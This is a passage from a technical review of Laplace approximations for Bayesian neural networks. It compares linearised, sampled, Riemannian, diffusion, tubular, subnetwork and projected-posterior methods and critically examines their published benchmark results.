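Linearised Laplace beat sampled Laplace on all eight datasets. It beat the MAP network on the three smallest datasets, did about equally well on the fourth smallest, and did worse on the four largest. This pattern is plausible because uncertainty about the weights matters most when data are scarce, but eight datasets are too few to establish it.

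Linearised Laplace had its worst result on digits. Its accuracy was 97.1%, against 97.7% for the MAP network, but its negative log-likelihood was three times as high and its ECE was 0.156, against 0.014. At 97% accuracy, a calibration error that large must be mostly underconfidence. Adding a second hidden layer raised the negative log-likelihood of sampled Laplace to 0.875 and left that of linearised Laplace almost unchanged at 0.250.

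The shape of the cross-entropy loss probably explains part of this. Its curvature with respect to the output is p(1 − p), which is only 0.001 for a training example that the network classifies with probability 0.999. Such an example therefore barely constrains the Gaussian, although the loss would rise steeply if the output moved far enough towards the wrong class. Linearising the network doesn't remove this error, because it comes from the quadratic approximation to the loss. Refitting the Gaussian to the linearised network's actual loss reduced the score on digits from 0.256 to 0.170, which supports this explanation, but the MAP network was still better.

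Discarding the correlations between weights also affects sampled and linearised predictions differently. In the two-weight network, a diagonal covariance made sampled predictions much better because it was narrower. With linearised predictions on the digits, it raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.256 to 0.401, because the correlations are useful once the flat directions no longer harm the fit.

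### The fixed mean and the borrowed features

In regression, linearised Laplace adds error bars to the MAP prediction but leaves the prediction unchanged, so it lacks one of the benefits of averaging over a posterior. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiment, averaging HMC samples raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by six percentage points over a single network. A Gaussian centred on one network's outputs can't be expected to do the same. In Immer and colleagues' image tests, linearised Laplace gained less than one point over the MAP network.

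Antorán Cabiscol counts the fixed mean as an advantage, because many other Bayesian methods improve the uncertainty estimates but worsen the fit. This is a good argument for someone who already has an accurate network and wants error bars, but it doesn't help someone who wants the posterior's own prediction.

A related objection is that the error bars describe a different model from the network. The linearised network is a linear regression whose features are the columns of the Jacobian. Training has already adapted those features to the data, and linearised Laplace uses the same data again to estimate the uncertainty. Antorán Cabiscol finds it somewhat surprising that this doesn't make the error bars too narrow. The intuition offered, without proof, is that training minimises the original network's loss, so it doesn't choose the features to maximise the linear model's marginal likelihood.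 One can also accept the objection and regard the linear model as a deliberate choice, in which case the method isn't meant to approximate the network's own posterior.

The derivation also assumes that training reached a MAP estimate, which rarely happens. If training stopped elsewhere, θ* isn't the minimum of the linearised loss, and the Gaussian has the wrong centre. That loss is convex, so further optimisation can find its minimum. Each step needs Jacobians for a batch of training examples, and Immer and colleagues ran this optimisation only for small problems.

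### Predictions far from the data

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so along any straight path away from the data its output eventually becomes a linear function of distance. The predictive mean of linearised Laplace is the network's own output, so it also becomes linear, and the predictive standard deviation grows linearly too.

This combination is useful for classification. Suppose the output at distance t has mean mt and standard deviation st. The MAP network's confidence tends to 1 as t grows, but the formula for the averaged probability tends to sigmoid(m/(s√(π/8))) because t cancels at large distances. If m and s are equal, the averaged confidence levels off at 0.83.

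In regression, the mean and standard deviation both change linearly with distance far from the data, and nothing cancels this change. Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) describe how this affects Bayesian optimisation in *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*. A common rule picks the input with the highest value of the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so it can keep choosing points further and further from the data. If the search has no bounds, there may be no highest value.

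They propose bounding the search and starting it from points spread evenly inside the bounds, which they say only partly mitigates the problem. Other options are different activation functions or a search rule that stays near the existing data.

Linearised Laplace performed well when the search space was bounded. Kristiadi and colleagues compared it with an ordinary Gaussian process whose covariance depends only on the distance between inputs, starting each search from 20 random points. On two standard test functions of two variables, linearised Laplace was competitive or better. On a 784-variable task, reproducing a particular handwritten digit, the ordinary Gaussian process did no better than random search, while linearised Laplace got close within a few steps. They attribute this to the networks' more accurate predictions. The experiment therefore supports using a network's learned features,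 but is only indirect evidence about the quality of the error bars.

### Jacobians, software and recent use

The Jacobian is the main computational obstacle for linearized Laplace. For a network with C outputs, computing it takes C backward passes per input, and it has C times as many entries as the network has weights. For a residual network with 25 million weights and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the Jacobian for a single image has 25 billion entries, which take up 100 gigabytes at four bytes each. Sampled Laplace needs only forward passes once it has drawn the weights.

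Linearity also offers a way around this difficulty. A draw from the posterior of a linear model solves a least-squares problem with randomly perturbed data. Stochastic gradient descent can find that solution using only Jacobian-vector products, which automatic differentiation computes without storing the Jacobian. Antorán Cabiscol applied this method to the 25-million-weight network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images. The thesis describes this as the first Bayesian inference at that scale that didn't assume that some of the weights were independent.

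Most users rely on versions that need less computation. Daxberger and colleagues released the PyTorch library laplace in 2021, with sampled and linearised predictions, several curvature approximations and both ways of tuning α. By default, the library applies the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, approximates the curvature with Kronecker factors, tunes α by marginal likelihood and predicts in closed form. Daxberger and colleagues chose the last layer partly because applying the method to all weights of an already trained network caused more underfitting.

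Weber and colleagues released laplax, a library for the JAX framework, in 2025. It represents curvature through matrix-vector products, and users can switch between sampled and linearised predictions with one setting. It also includes FSP-Laplace, a 2024 variant that places the prior on functions instead of weights. The first release had no built-in Kronecker factorisation. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still considered ensembles the standard for estimating uncertainty in deep learning, and neither library has given the Laplace approximation that status.

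Weber and colleagues demonstrated laplax on noisy points from a sine curve, using a three-layer tanh network with 50 hidden units. They tuned it in four ways, pairing each of two criteria with each of two search methods. The table gives the range of negative log-likelihoods across the four.

| Curvature | Linearised | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Full matrix | 0.51 to 1.44 | 2.12 to 4.36 |
| Leading eigenvectors (Lanczos) | 0.50 to 1.38 | 2.39 to 2.87 |
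| Diagonal | 0.77 to 2.58 | 1.02 to 2.54 |
| Full matrix, last layer only | 0.45 to 1.53 | 0.54 to 1.83 |

The last row indicates how precise the comparison is. A network is linear in its last layer's weights, so the two kinds of prediction should agree there, but they differed by 0.07 to 0.30 under the same tuning procedure. With the full matrix or its leading eigenvectors, linearised Laplace was better by well over that amount under every procedure. With a diagonal covariance, each kind of prediction was better under two of the four procedures.

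## Repairs that let the distribution follow the curved loss surface

Linearised Laplace handles the curvature by replacing the network with an approximation that is linear in the weights. Several other methods keep the original network and change where the samples land. These methods also help test why sampled Laplace fails. If it fails because its samples leave the curved set of good weights in a straight line, the same random draws should give good networks when their paths bend with that set.

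### Geodesics on the loss surface

Bergamin and colleagues treat the loss as a landscape with height L(θ) above each point of weight space. A small step d changes the height by ∇L · d, so by Pythagoras its squared length on the surface is

|d|² + (∇L · d)² = dᵀMd, with M = I + ∇L∇Lᵀ

A matrix like M, which defines lengths and angles at every point, is a Riemannian metric. M makes a step up a steep slope longer but doesn't change the length of a step along a level valley floor.

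The Gaussian itself stays the same. At the MAP estimate the gradient is zero, so M is the identity, and the method uses the usual Laplace covariance H⁻¹ on the plane that touches the surface there. But a draw v is now a starting velocity instead of a displacement. A particle leaves θ* with velocity v and slides over the surface for one unit of time, without friction or gravity. Its path is a geodesic, the equivalent of a straight line on a curved surface, and the sample is the point where it ends. Seen from above, the path c(t) obeys

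c″ = −∇L(c) (c′ᵀ H(c) c′) / (1 + |∇L(c)|²)

Where the loss curves upward along the direction of travel, the acceleration points downhill and bends the path away from higher loss. The path stays straight where the loss is exactly flat.

The particle's speed on the surface is constant, so its path has length |v|. It can't climb higher than that, so the sample's loss exceeds the minimum by at most |v|. In the two-weight network of the first section, a draw one standard deviation along the flat direction has length 7.07. The straight step raised L by about 3,125, but the geodesic raises it by at most 7.07, so the output stays between −0.2 and 2.2 (the target is 1).

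The disadvantage is that each sample takes a lot of computation. Bergamin and colleagues solve the differential equation separately for each sample with a standard Runge–Kutta method, and every evaluation needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training data. The number of solver steps grows with the number of weights. Using a random subset of the data for the path, but not for the covariance, makes each step faster.

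### Predictions with and without a tuned prior

Bergamin and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 5,000 images from MNIST and another on 5,000 from Fashion-MNIST. Each network had roughly 1,800 weights, judging from their description. They averaged 25 samples, with and without tuning the prior precision α by marginal likelihood after training. The table gives accuracy, with negative log-likelihood in brackets.

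| Prediction | MNIST, tuned | MNIST, untuned | Fashion-MNIST, tuned | Fashion-MNIST, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 95.0% (0.17) | 95.0% (0.17) | 79.9% (0.54) | 79.9% (0.54) |
| Sampled Laplace | 88.7% (0.87) | 8.1% (2.52) | 74.9% (1.03) | 10.2% (2.55) |
| Linearised Laplace | 94.9% (0.20) | 94.0% (0.35) | 79.9% (0.55) | 79.2% (0.64) |
| Riemannian Laplace | 96.7% (0.12) | 96.2% (0.18) | 83.3% (0.47) | 82.7% (0.53) |

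Without tuning, sampled Laplace does no better than guessing, while the Riemannian version, which starts from the same Gaussian, is more accurate than the MAP network. We would expect this result if straight-line sampling causes the failure.

The limit on the rise in loss also explains why the Riemannian version is less sensitive to the prior. Dividing α by 100 makes a draw at most ten times as long, so the limit grows at most tenfold, whereas a straight step of one standard deviation in the two-weight network would raise the loss 10,000 times as much. In a small regression problem, the samples followed the data well with a tuned prior, but Bergamin and colleagues say the method still suffers if the Hessian is extremely degenerate, because the starting velocities become huge.

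On six small classification datasets, Riemannian Laplace had the lowest average negative log-likelihood every time. These gains look less impressive beside Immer and colleagues' results for the same kind of network:

| Dataset | MAP, Bergamin | Riemannian, Bergamin | MAP, Immer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle outlines | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Types of glass | 2.08 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Ionosphere radar | 1.03 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

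The comparison is rough because the data splits and training settings differ, but it suggests that the Riemannian samples mostly repaired badly overconfident MAP networks, and that better training settings might have achieved as much.

The gains in accuracy over the MAP network may have a similar explanation. If training stops before the gradient reaches zero, the acceleration at the start of the path points downhill for most draws, so solving the equation also continues the training. An accuracy of 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST is low enough that more training could improve it. Averaging over samples can also raise accuracy, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

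Results on detecting unfamiliar images depended on the dataset and on whether the prior was tuned. The Riemannian version had a higher AUROC than linearised Laplace on all three test sets when the networks were trained on MNIST, with or without tuning. With networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and an untuned prior, its AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.90, compared with 0.91 to 0.94 for linearised Laplace.

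### Samples that stop too early

The same limit on the climb makes the spread of the samples too narrow even when the posterior is Gaussian. For one weight with L = ½hθ², the ordinary Laplace approximation is exact. With h = 10,000, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.01. A draw at 0.01 should stay there, but most of the geodesic's length goes into the climb, so it ends at 0.0014. With h = 1, the standard deviation is 1, and a draw at 1 ends at 0.89. The relative error grows with the amount of data because h does.

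Having many dimensions has a similar effect. For a network with 410,880 weights, a prior precision of 1 and no data, the posterior is the prior. A typical draw from it lies about 641 from the centre, but the geodesic ends only about 36 from the centre.

This makes the experiment with the same draws harder to interpret, because a Riemannian sample follows the surface but also stays closer to the MAP estimate θ*, and a narrower Gaussian would also improve the fit. The experiment lacks a control that shrinks an ordinary Laplace Gaussian until its samples lie as close to θ* as the Riemannian ones do. Tuning α also narrows the Gaussian, but it uses marginal likelihood to set the width and doesn't match these distances.

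In one variant of their method, Bergamin and colleagues applied the geodesics to the linearised network, whose loss is exactly quadratic in regression and so has no curved valley. On a two-dimensional classification problem with an untuned prior, this raised the negative log-likelihood from 0.40 to 0.88. They found that the predictions were overconfident and attributed this to the loss regularising the geodesics too strongly. Computing the paths from random subsets of the data reduced the problem.

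In *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric* (2024), Yu, Hartmann and colleagues show that the original metric gives approximations that are too narrow and remain biased even with unlimited data. They derive variants that are exact in that limit. One variant replaces M with a metric based on the Fisher information. For regression with Gaussian noise, this metric is GGN + αI when it includes the prior. Its geodesics follow a graph of the network's training outputs instead of its loss. If the outputs are linear in the weights, this graph is flat, so the geodesics are straight and the samples keep the correct Gaussian distribution.

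The guarantee for unlimited data needs regularity conditions like those of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which networks violate. The Fisher metric also takes more computation than the original M, whose equation is simple because M differs from the identity by a single outer product. David describes the Fisher version as more faithful but says that its volume corrections need log-determinants, which take a lot of computation.

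### Random walks that recompute the GGN

Roy and colleagues replace the single smooth path with a random walk. Many small Gaussian steps, each with covariance proportional to (GGN + αI)⁻¹, add up to an ordinary Laplace sample if every step uses the GGN at the MAP estimate. Roy and colleagues instead recompute the GGN after each step, so the directions of the noise turn as the walk moves. Their simulation omits a correction for how the metric changes with position, because computing the correction takes too much computation.

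They describe linearised Laplace as a single step of this process. With one step, the directions that leave the training outputs unchanged are those in the kernel at θ*, as in the linearised network. With several steps, the walk can use the original network and adjust as the kernel changes.

The process consists of two walks. The first moves only along the surface of weights that give the same training outputs, so its predictions stay fixed at the training inputs but can vary elsewhere. The second moves only in directions that change the training outputs. Roy and colleagues alternated the two on a sine curve to get the full distribution. For image classification, they tested only the second, which they call Laplace diffusion.

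Laplace diffusion reached 98.7% accuracy on MNIST and 90.5% on CIFAR-10, higher than linearised Laplace and far higher than sampled Laplace with the same prior precision. So sampled weights can give good predictions without linearisation.

This is weaker evidence for following the surface than it seems, because Laplace diffusion also removes the noise in the flat directions. Each step added noise along at most 2,000 leading eigenvectors, out of 44,000 directions, in the MNIST network, and at most 5,000 out of 272,378 in the CIFAR-10 network. A Gaussian restricted to the leading eigenvectors at θ*, without recomputing them at each step, might have predicted about as well. In Roy and colleagues' small experiments, samples from the image of the GGN alone fitted the training data without any walk. The benchmarks on the larger networks don't include such a Gaussian for comparison.

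The MAP network had 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 91.3% on CIFAR-10. In another set of CIFAR-10 results, Laplace diffusion reached only 88.9% accuracy, with a negative log-likelihood of 0.40 against 0.33 for the MAP network. It was also slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.87 for CIFAR-100 images and 0.86 against 0.88 for house numbers. Laplace diffusion avoids the failure of sampled Laplace, but on CIFAR-10 its uncertainty brought no measurable benefit over a single network.

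### A tube along one valley

David's tubular approximation, published in December 2025, does the geometric work once instead of for every sample. It builds a chain of points along a valley of the loss, called the spine, and surrounds each point with a Gaussian. Starting from θ*, the algorithm repeats these operations:

1. Find the direction of smallest curvature at the current point and take a short step along it.
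2. Move back towards the valley floor with a gradient step at right angles to that direction.
3. Carry a small set of steep directions over to the new point, and compute the Gaussian's covariance within them.

Each sample uses one random number to pick a point on the spine and 20 or 30 others to set the displacement in the steep directions. The original network then makes the prediction with the sampled weights. If the network uses batch normalisation, David first recomputes the normalisation statistics for those weights on some training images.

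David tested the method on ResNet-18, a residual network with about 11 million weights. The table gives results for CIFAR-100, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The ensemble has five separately trained networks, and both Laplace baselines cover only the last layer's weights.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 78.4% | 0.79 | 0.016 | 0.88 |
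| Tubular | 74.5% | 0.95 | 0.017 | 0.83 |
| MAP | 74.2% | 1.04 | 0.095 | 0.80 |
| Sampled Laplace | 72.8% | 1.34 | 0.263 | 0.85 |
| Linearised Laplace | 73.9% | 1.48 | 0.364 | 0.87 |

The tube matches the ensemble's calibration with a fifth of the training, but it has almost the same accuracy as the MAP network and lacks most of the ensemble's gain in likelihood. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, where the tube had an ECE of 0.006 and the ensemble 0.007, but the ensemble was more accurate (95.2% against 94.2%).

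The good calibration may come from tuning rather than from the valley, because David chose the tube's width by its likelihood on validation data. The comparison omits the simplest way to improve calibration, which is to divide the MAP network's outputs by a single number fitted on the same data. The Laplace baselines also don't test the effect of curvature, because they cover only the last layer's weights, and the network is linear in those.

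David used full-network baselines on two small problems. For a noisy sine curve and a network with about 2,600 weights, the negative log-likelihood was 3.90 for sampled Laplace, 0.95 for linearised Laplace and 0.03 for the tube. But the best width factor found in the search was 0.005, the smallest value considered, so the steep directions got only 0.5% of the standard deviation that the curvature implies. Much of the improvement could therefore come from having very little noise.

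One axis also covers very little of the flat space. Kühn and Rosenow's CIFAR-10 network had 409,980 nearly flat directions, and a spine follows one at a time. The algorithm adds noise around the spine only in the steepest 20 or 30 directions, so at each point ResNet-18's millions of other directions get none. David argues that the surrounding Gaussian covers the other flat directions because low curvature gives them a large variance, but this applies only to a Gaussian with noise in every direction.

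With so many nearly flat directions, the flattest one is also close to arbitrary. If several eigenvalues are equal, any linear combination of their eigenvectors is equally flat, and small errors in the estimated curvature determine which direction the algorithm finds. The next step may therefore follow an unrelated direction.

The spine is much shorter than the distance from θ* to a typical Laplace sample. On CIFAR-100 it had 40 steps of length 0.01, for a total length of 0.4. That is ample for a single direction, because David used a prior standard deviation of about 0.06 for the convolutional layers. But if all 11 million flat or nearly flat directions had that standard deviation, a Laplace sample would lie about 200 away from θ*.

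The gradient correction might account for most of the spine's movement, in which case the spine would consist largely of continued training. For CIFAR-100, David rescaled the correction so that a typical weight moves by a fixed amount η. Over 11 million weights, the correction then has a length of about 3,300η, which exceeds the 0.01 step along the valley unless η is below about 0.000003. The experiments don't test how much the valley direction itself contributes.

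### Universality and learned transformations

All these methods start with Gaussian draws and move them by some rule. Da Costa, Mucsányi and Hennig study two general families of such methods in *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions* (2025). One family moves the draws with a smooth invertible map, and the other moves them along the geodesics of a metric. They prove that both families are universal, meaning that under mild regularity conditions the right map or metric can reproduce any target distribution.

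A one-dimensional example shows why this doesn't help to choose a metric. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian and F that of the posterior. The map F⁻¹(Φ(z)) turns a Gaussian draw z into an exact posterior draw, but using it requires F, which the approximation was supposed to find. The same difficulty arises for metrics, because a perfect map can be used to define a metric whose geodesics are the images of straight lines under that map. Finding a perfect metric can therefore be as hard as finding the posterior. David reasonably cites universality to justify looking for geometric approximations, but universality gives no reason to prefer a tube.

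For some symmetries, a good map is known in advance. In the two-weight network, setting w₁ = reᵗ and w₂ = re⁻ᵗ straightens the valley, because the output depends only on r. Real networks also have many approximately flat directions with no such formula.

One can instead learn the map from data. Kristiadi, Eschenhagen and Hennig do this in *Posterior Refinement Improves Sample Efficiency in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2022), using a normalising flow, a chain of simple invertible functions with adjustable parameters. If the chain T turns a Laplace draw z into weights θ = T(z), the density of the result is

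log q(θ) = log q₀(z) − log |det T′(z)|

where q₀ is the Laplace Gaussian and T′ is the matrix of derivatives of T. Since this density is computable, the flow's parameters can be fitted by maximising the evidence lower bound, as in variational inference. Starting from the Laplace Gaussian leaves less for the flow to learn than starting from an arbitrary one.

Bergamin and colleagues report that a flow made of a few such functions is enough to improve the approximation for the last layer, though it requires training an additional model. This result doesn't test the explanation based on curved valleys, because the network is linear in the last layer's weights. The flow has to correct only the skewness and other non-Gaussian features that the cross-entropy loss causes. A flow over all the weights would also have to bend the distribution to follow the valleys.

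### Less memorisation in generative models

Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) apply Riemannian Laplace to networks that generate data in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*. Such a network turns random noise into new examples, but with little training data it may reproduce its training examples instead. To reduce this copying, they perturb the trained network's weights. They count an output as memorised if it is much closer to one training example than to any other.

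Their one-dimensional experiment compared straight and curved paths. The target distribution had two peaks, and the training set had two points, one at the centre of each peak. They drew 1,000 sets of weights from the Laplace Gaussian and used the same draws as starting velocities for 1,000 geodesics. Straight steps reduced memorisation the most, but the generated data matched the target poorly. The geodesics reduced memorisation less and gave a much better match.

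Gegenfurtner and colleagues also prove that a Riemannian sample never ends further from the MAP estimate than the straight step with the same starting velocity v. The path on the surface has length |v|, and its projection onto weight space can't be longer. This helps preserve what the generator has learned, but it also means that their experiment, like Bergamin and colleagues' comparisons, can't separate the effect of following the curved surface from the effect of staying closer to the MAP estimate.

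Gegenfurtner and colleagues then trained an image generator on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed only its first-layer weights, moving them along one eigenvector of the Hessian at a time. Along the steepest direction, the straight path soon gave meaningless images, while the curved path kept them recognisable. But the images became less varied, and three different noise inputs all produced the same deer. Along the direction with the smallest positive curvature, the images hardly changed. The experiment, which they present as a proof of concept, doesn't use samples from the full Laplace Gaussian.

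### Computation and network size

| Method | Extra computation | Largest network tested |
|---|---|---|
| Riemannian Laplace | One differential equation per sample | About 1,800 weights |
| Laplace diffusion | Leading eigenvectors at every step of every sample | 272,378 weights |
| Tubular | Eigenvectors at each spine point, computed once | About 11 million weights |
| Learned transformation | Training a flow | Last layer only |

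The first row refers to Bergamin and colleagues' classifiers. Gegenfurtner and colleagues' image generator was much larger, but they perturbed only its first layer.

Roy and colleagues say that a Laplace diffusion sample takes longer than an ordinary Laplace sample by a constant factor, the number of steps. An ordinary Laplace sample already takes a lot of computation at this level of accuracy. On CIFAR-10 they used a step size of 0.2 and drew 20 samples on H100 GPUs. If the walk lasts one unit of time, each sample takes five steps, so the 20 samples require 100 separate eigenvector calculations, each with 5,000 products of the GGN with a vector.

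The tubular method trades computation for storage. David compares the spine's 40 weight vectors with the ensemble's five, but the algorithm also stores 30 steep directions for each of the 40. For a network with 11 million weights at four bytes each, the vectors and directions together take about 55 gigabytes, compared with 0.2 for the ensemble. The method also averages 25 sampled networks per prediction, five times as many as the ensemble.

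## Repairs that restrict the Gaussian or use several

One can keep an ordinary Gaussian but give it variance only in some weights or directions, rather than bending it to follow the valleys of the loss. Any weights or directions that cause the misfit can be fixed at their trained values. Removing variance should improve the fit, so a better fit alone doesn't show that the remaining variance describes the uncertainty left by the data.

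### Random weights in the last layer

Last-layer Laplace treats only the last layer's weights W as random. That layer computes Wφ(x), where φ(x) is the vector of features that the earlier layers produce from the input x. The network's output is linear in W, so sampled and linearised predictions agree, and even a large step in a flat direction leaves the training outputs unchanged.

The disadvantage is that this method treats the features as certain. Two inputs with the same features get the same prediction and variance, even if one is a familiar image and the other is unfamiliar. In regression, the distribution of the output at each input is also always Gaussian.

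Randomness in an earlier layer removes the second limitation. Sharma and colleagues prove that a wide enough network with n outputs can approximate any continuous distribution of outputs given inputs using only n Gaussian biases before its last layer, with all other weights fixed. One can write such a distribution as y = g(η, x), where η is noise independent of x, and a wide network can approximate g. The theorem concerns the predictions a network can express, and doesn't imply that a Gaussian over those biases resembles a posterior.

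Across four inference methods and eight datasets, Sharma and colleagues found no systematic benefit from making every weight random. In one small network, HMC over the first hidden layer alone represented uncertainty as well as HMC over all the weights, and ran about seven times faster. Good predictions from a partly random network are therefore weak evidence about how well a Gaussian approximates the posterior over all the weights.

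### Subnetworks

Subnetwork Laplace treats a chosen subset S of the weights as random and fixes the others at the MAP estimate. Let Ω be the precision matrix for all the weights and g the gradient of the output at a new input. The linearised variance is gᵀΩ⁻¹g when all the weights are random and g_SᵀΩ_SS⁻¹g_S when only those in S are, where the subscripts select the rows and columns for S.

*Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (Raha, Khare and Patra, 2026) proves that the subset's variance is never larger than the full variance and never falls as the subset grows. The proof is for an idealised average over inputs like the training data, but the result holds at every input. This is because the full variance is the maximum of 2gᵀv − vᵀΩv over all vectors v, and the subset's variance is the maximum over only those that are zero outside S. Mean-field inference, by contrast, can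 overestimate the variance at inputs like the training data.

The choice of weights matters a great deal. If the gradients of different weights are uncorrelated, a weight with mean squared gradient a contributes

a / (Na/σ² + α)

to the average variance, where σ² is the noise variance and α the prior precision. This increases with a, so the best subset has the largest gradients. An older rule from 2021 keeps the weights with the largest individual variances, which are those with the smallest gradients. Raha and colleagues prove that, for a class of gradient correlations that treats all weights alike and with equal prior variances, the largest-gradient rule becomes the best possible choice as data accumulate and the older rule the worst.

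Their criterion, however, averages over inputs from the training distribution. A weight that hardly affects the output on those inputs may affect it strongly on others, and the largest-gradient rule discards it. The rule may therefore be a poor choice for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though it is the best one for matching variances on familiar inputs.

When gradients are correlated, the largest ones can be near-duplicates. A second method in the same paper, Greedy-Laplace, starts with twice as many candidate weights as it needs and picks from them one at a time. After each pick, it subtracts from the precision matrix what the chosen weight accounts for. The paper describes this as keeping the most variable weights, but the algorithm picks the weight with the largest remaining precision, which means the smallest conditional variance. The method works because it avoids redundant gradients.

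Raha and colleagues tested both methods on a network with 98,801 weights that predicts a song's release year, and on a 110-layer residual network with 1.73 million weights that separates two groups of CIFAR-10 classes. Both methods came closer to the full linearised standard deviation than the older rule did, and they matched or beat last-layer Laplace when the number of random weights was similar. The greedy method's advantage was clearest in the largest network.

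They also used the variances to guide exploration in a game where large rewards occur in only 9.75% of the space. When 100 of the 11,001 weights were treated as random, the greedily chosen subnetwork lost less reward than the other subnetworks, while the MAP network without uncertainty did poorly. A small subset of the weights can therefore give useful uncertainty estimates. But all these tests used linearised predictions, so they measure closeness to linearised Laplace and not to the network's own posterior.

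### Directions along which the data fix the weights

Some repairs restrict the Gaussian to chosen directions in weight space, each of which can combine all the weights. An early example is SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), from 2019. It records the weights that stochastic gradient descent visits late in training, then uses their average as the mean and their spread to build a covariance that is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a low-rank matrix. SWAG doesn't need a Hessian, but the width of its Gaussian depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as the data.

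The active subspaces of Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, use the curvature directly. They compute the d leading eigenvectors of the GGN with the Lanczos algorithm and draw weights

θ = θ* + z₁p₁ + … + z_d p_d

where p_j is the j-th eigenvector and z_j is Gaussian with variance 1/(βλ_j + 1/σ₀²). Here λ_j is the eigenvalue for the mean loss and σ₀² is the prior variance. The ordinary posterior for regression has β = N/σ². Edeling and Coveney prefer β = 1/σ², which gives all N observations together the weight of one.

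They add directions until the 90% intervals from sampled networks contain 90% of held-out observations. On a noisy sum of two sine waves, with 2,701 weights and 50 training points, the ordinary posterior needed 31 directions and the mean-loss version needed 2. With 1,000 training points, the ordinary posterior needed 43 and its mean prediction became clearly worse, while the mean-loss version still needed 2. On 1,030 measurements of concrete strength, with about a million weights, the mean-loss version needed 3 directions, while the ordinary posterior's intervals contained only about 60% of held-out observations with 50 directions.

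These results mostly reflect the criterion. It measures how well the intervals cover noisy observations, but the intervals include only the uncertainty from the weights, not the observation noise. Averaged over the training inputs, each direction adds at most 1/β to the linearised output variance, where 1/β is σ²/N for the ordinary posterior and σ² for the mean-loss version. One or two directions of the mean-loss version can therefore add about as much variance as the noise would, while the ordinary posterior needs a number of directions comparable to N.

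This also explains the low coverage of the linearised predictions. With 50 directions, the weights contribute a variance of at most 0.5σ² for N = 100 and 0.05σ² for N = 1,000. If that variance were spread evenly around a correct fit, intervals of two standard deviations either way would cover about 84% and 35% of the observations. Edeling and Coveney report about 75% and 40%. Intervals that also included the noise would cover about 95% even with no uncertainty in the weights. Low coverage by this criterion is therefore not evidence that the ordinary posterior is overconfident. Edeling and Coveney acknowledge that the two versions define different posteriors.

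The experiment is better evidence about underfitting. The ordinary version's mean got worse when the Gaussian included many directions of weak curvature, and linearising the network corrected it. Both results fit the explanation that long, straight steps leave the set of good weights.

### Directions that the data leave open

The projected posterior of Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, makes the opposite choice. The Laplace covariance is the sum of a part in the image of the GGN, which the data narrow, and a part in its kernel, where the variance stays at 1/α. The projected posterior drops the first part:

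q(θ) = Gaussian with mean θ* and covariance (1/α) UUᵀ

The columns of U form an orthonormal basis of the kernel. In a linearised network, moving the weights within the kernel doesn't change the outputs at the training inputs, so the variance of those outputs is exactly zero. The output variance at a new input is positive if the gradient at that input isn't a linear combination of the training gradients.

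The Laplace approximation approaches this Gaussian as the noise in the data tends to zero, because its variance in the image of the GGN then vanishes. The Gaussian suits pictures with reliable labels better than noisy measurements, and Miani and colleagues leave noisy data as an open problem. They bound the difference between the two covariances by 1/(τ + α), where τ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the GGN. When τ is much smaller than α, as is likely when the eigenvalues decay gradually, the bound is about as large as the Laplace variance.

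They define underfitting as a difference between the average prediction and the MAP prediction on training data, then say that linearised Laplace underfits because its variance on that data is positive. This doesn't follow from their definition, because the mean of linearised Laplace equals the MAP output. Some variance at the training inputs is also correct when the data are noisy.

The guarantee covers only the linearised network. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, it was the kernel steps that spoiled the original network's fit. The length of these steps depends on α, which Miani and colleagues choose by maximising the marginal likelihood. For a GGN of rank k, that means maximising (k/2) log α − (α/2)|θ*|², which gives α = k/|θ*|². (Their paper prints the reciprocal, which is the best variance, not the best precision.) A typical sample then lies √((P − k)/k) times as far from θ* as θ*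 lies from zero, where P is the number of weights. When P = 10k, the factor is 3, which is too far to expect the first-order expansion to describe the original network.

### Sampling by alternating projections

A sample from the projected posterior is a Gaussian draw ε with variance 1/α in every direction, projected onto the kernel and added to θ*. If M is the matrix of training gradients, the projection is

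ε − Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹Mε

M has one row for each pair of training example and output. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and ten classes, MMᵀ would have 250 billion entries and take up a terabyte at four bytes per entry.

Miani and colleagues avoid this by splitting the training set into batches. A step leaves all the training outputs unchanged if it leaves those of every batch unchanged, so the kernel is the intersection of the batches' kernels. John von Neumann showed that repeatedly projecting onto two subspaces in turn converges to the projection onto their intersection, and the same holds for any finite number. With 32 images per batch, each projection only requires inverting a 320-by-320 matrix.

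In an example with three weights and two batches, the first batch fixes w₁ and the second fixes w₁ + w₂, so only w₃ is free. If the initial draw is (1, 2, 3), the first projection gives (0, 2, 3) and the second gives (−1, 1, 3). The next round gives (0, 1, 3) and then (−0.5, 0.5, 3). Each further round halves the error, so the limit is (0, 0, 3).

The speed of convergence depends on the angle between the batches' gradients, which is 45 degrees here. Convergence would be much slower if the gradients were nearly parallel. Stopping early leaves a component in the sample that still changes the training outputs. When a network has many more weights than constraints, each sample takes about as much computation as training for one epoch per round.

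A network with many outputs needs a further shortcut, the loss-projected posterior. Its matrix has one row per training example, the gradient of that example's loss, so a sample preserves each training loss to first order but may change the outputs. Miani and colleagues needed this version for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and for a model that generates images.

### Results of the projected posterior

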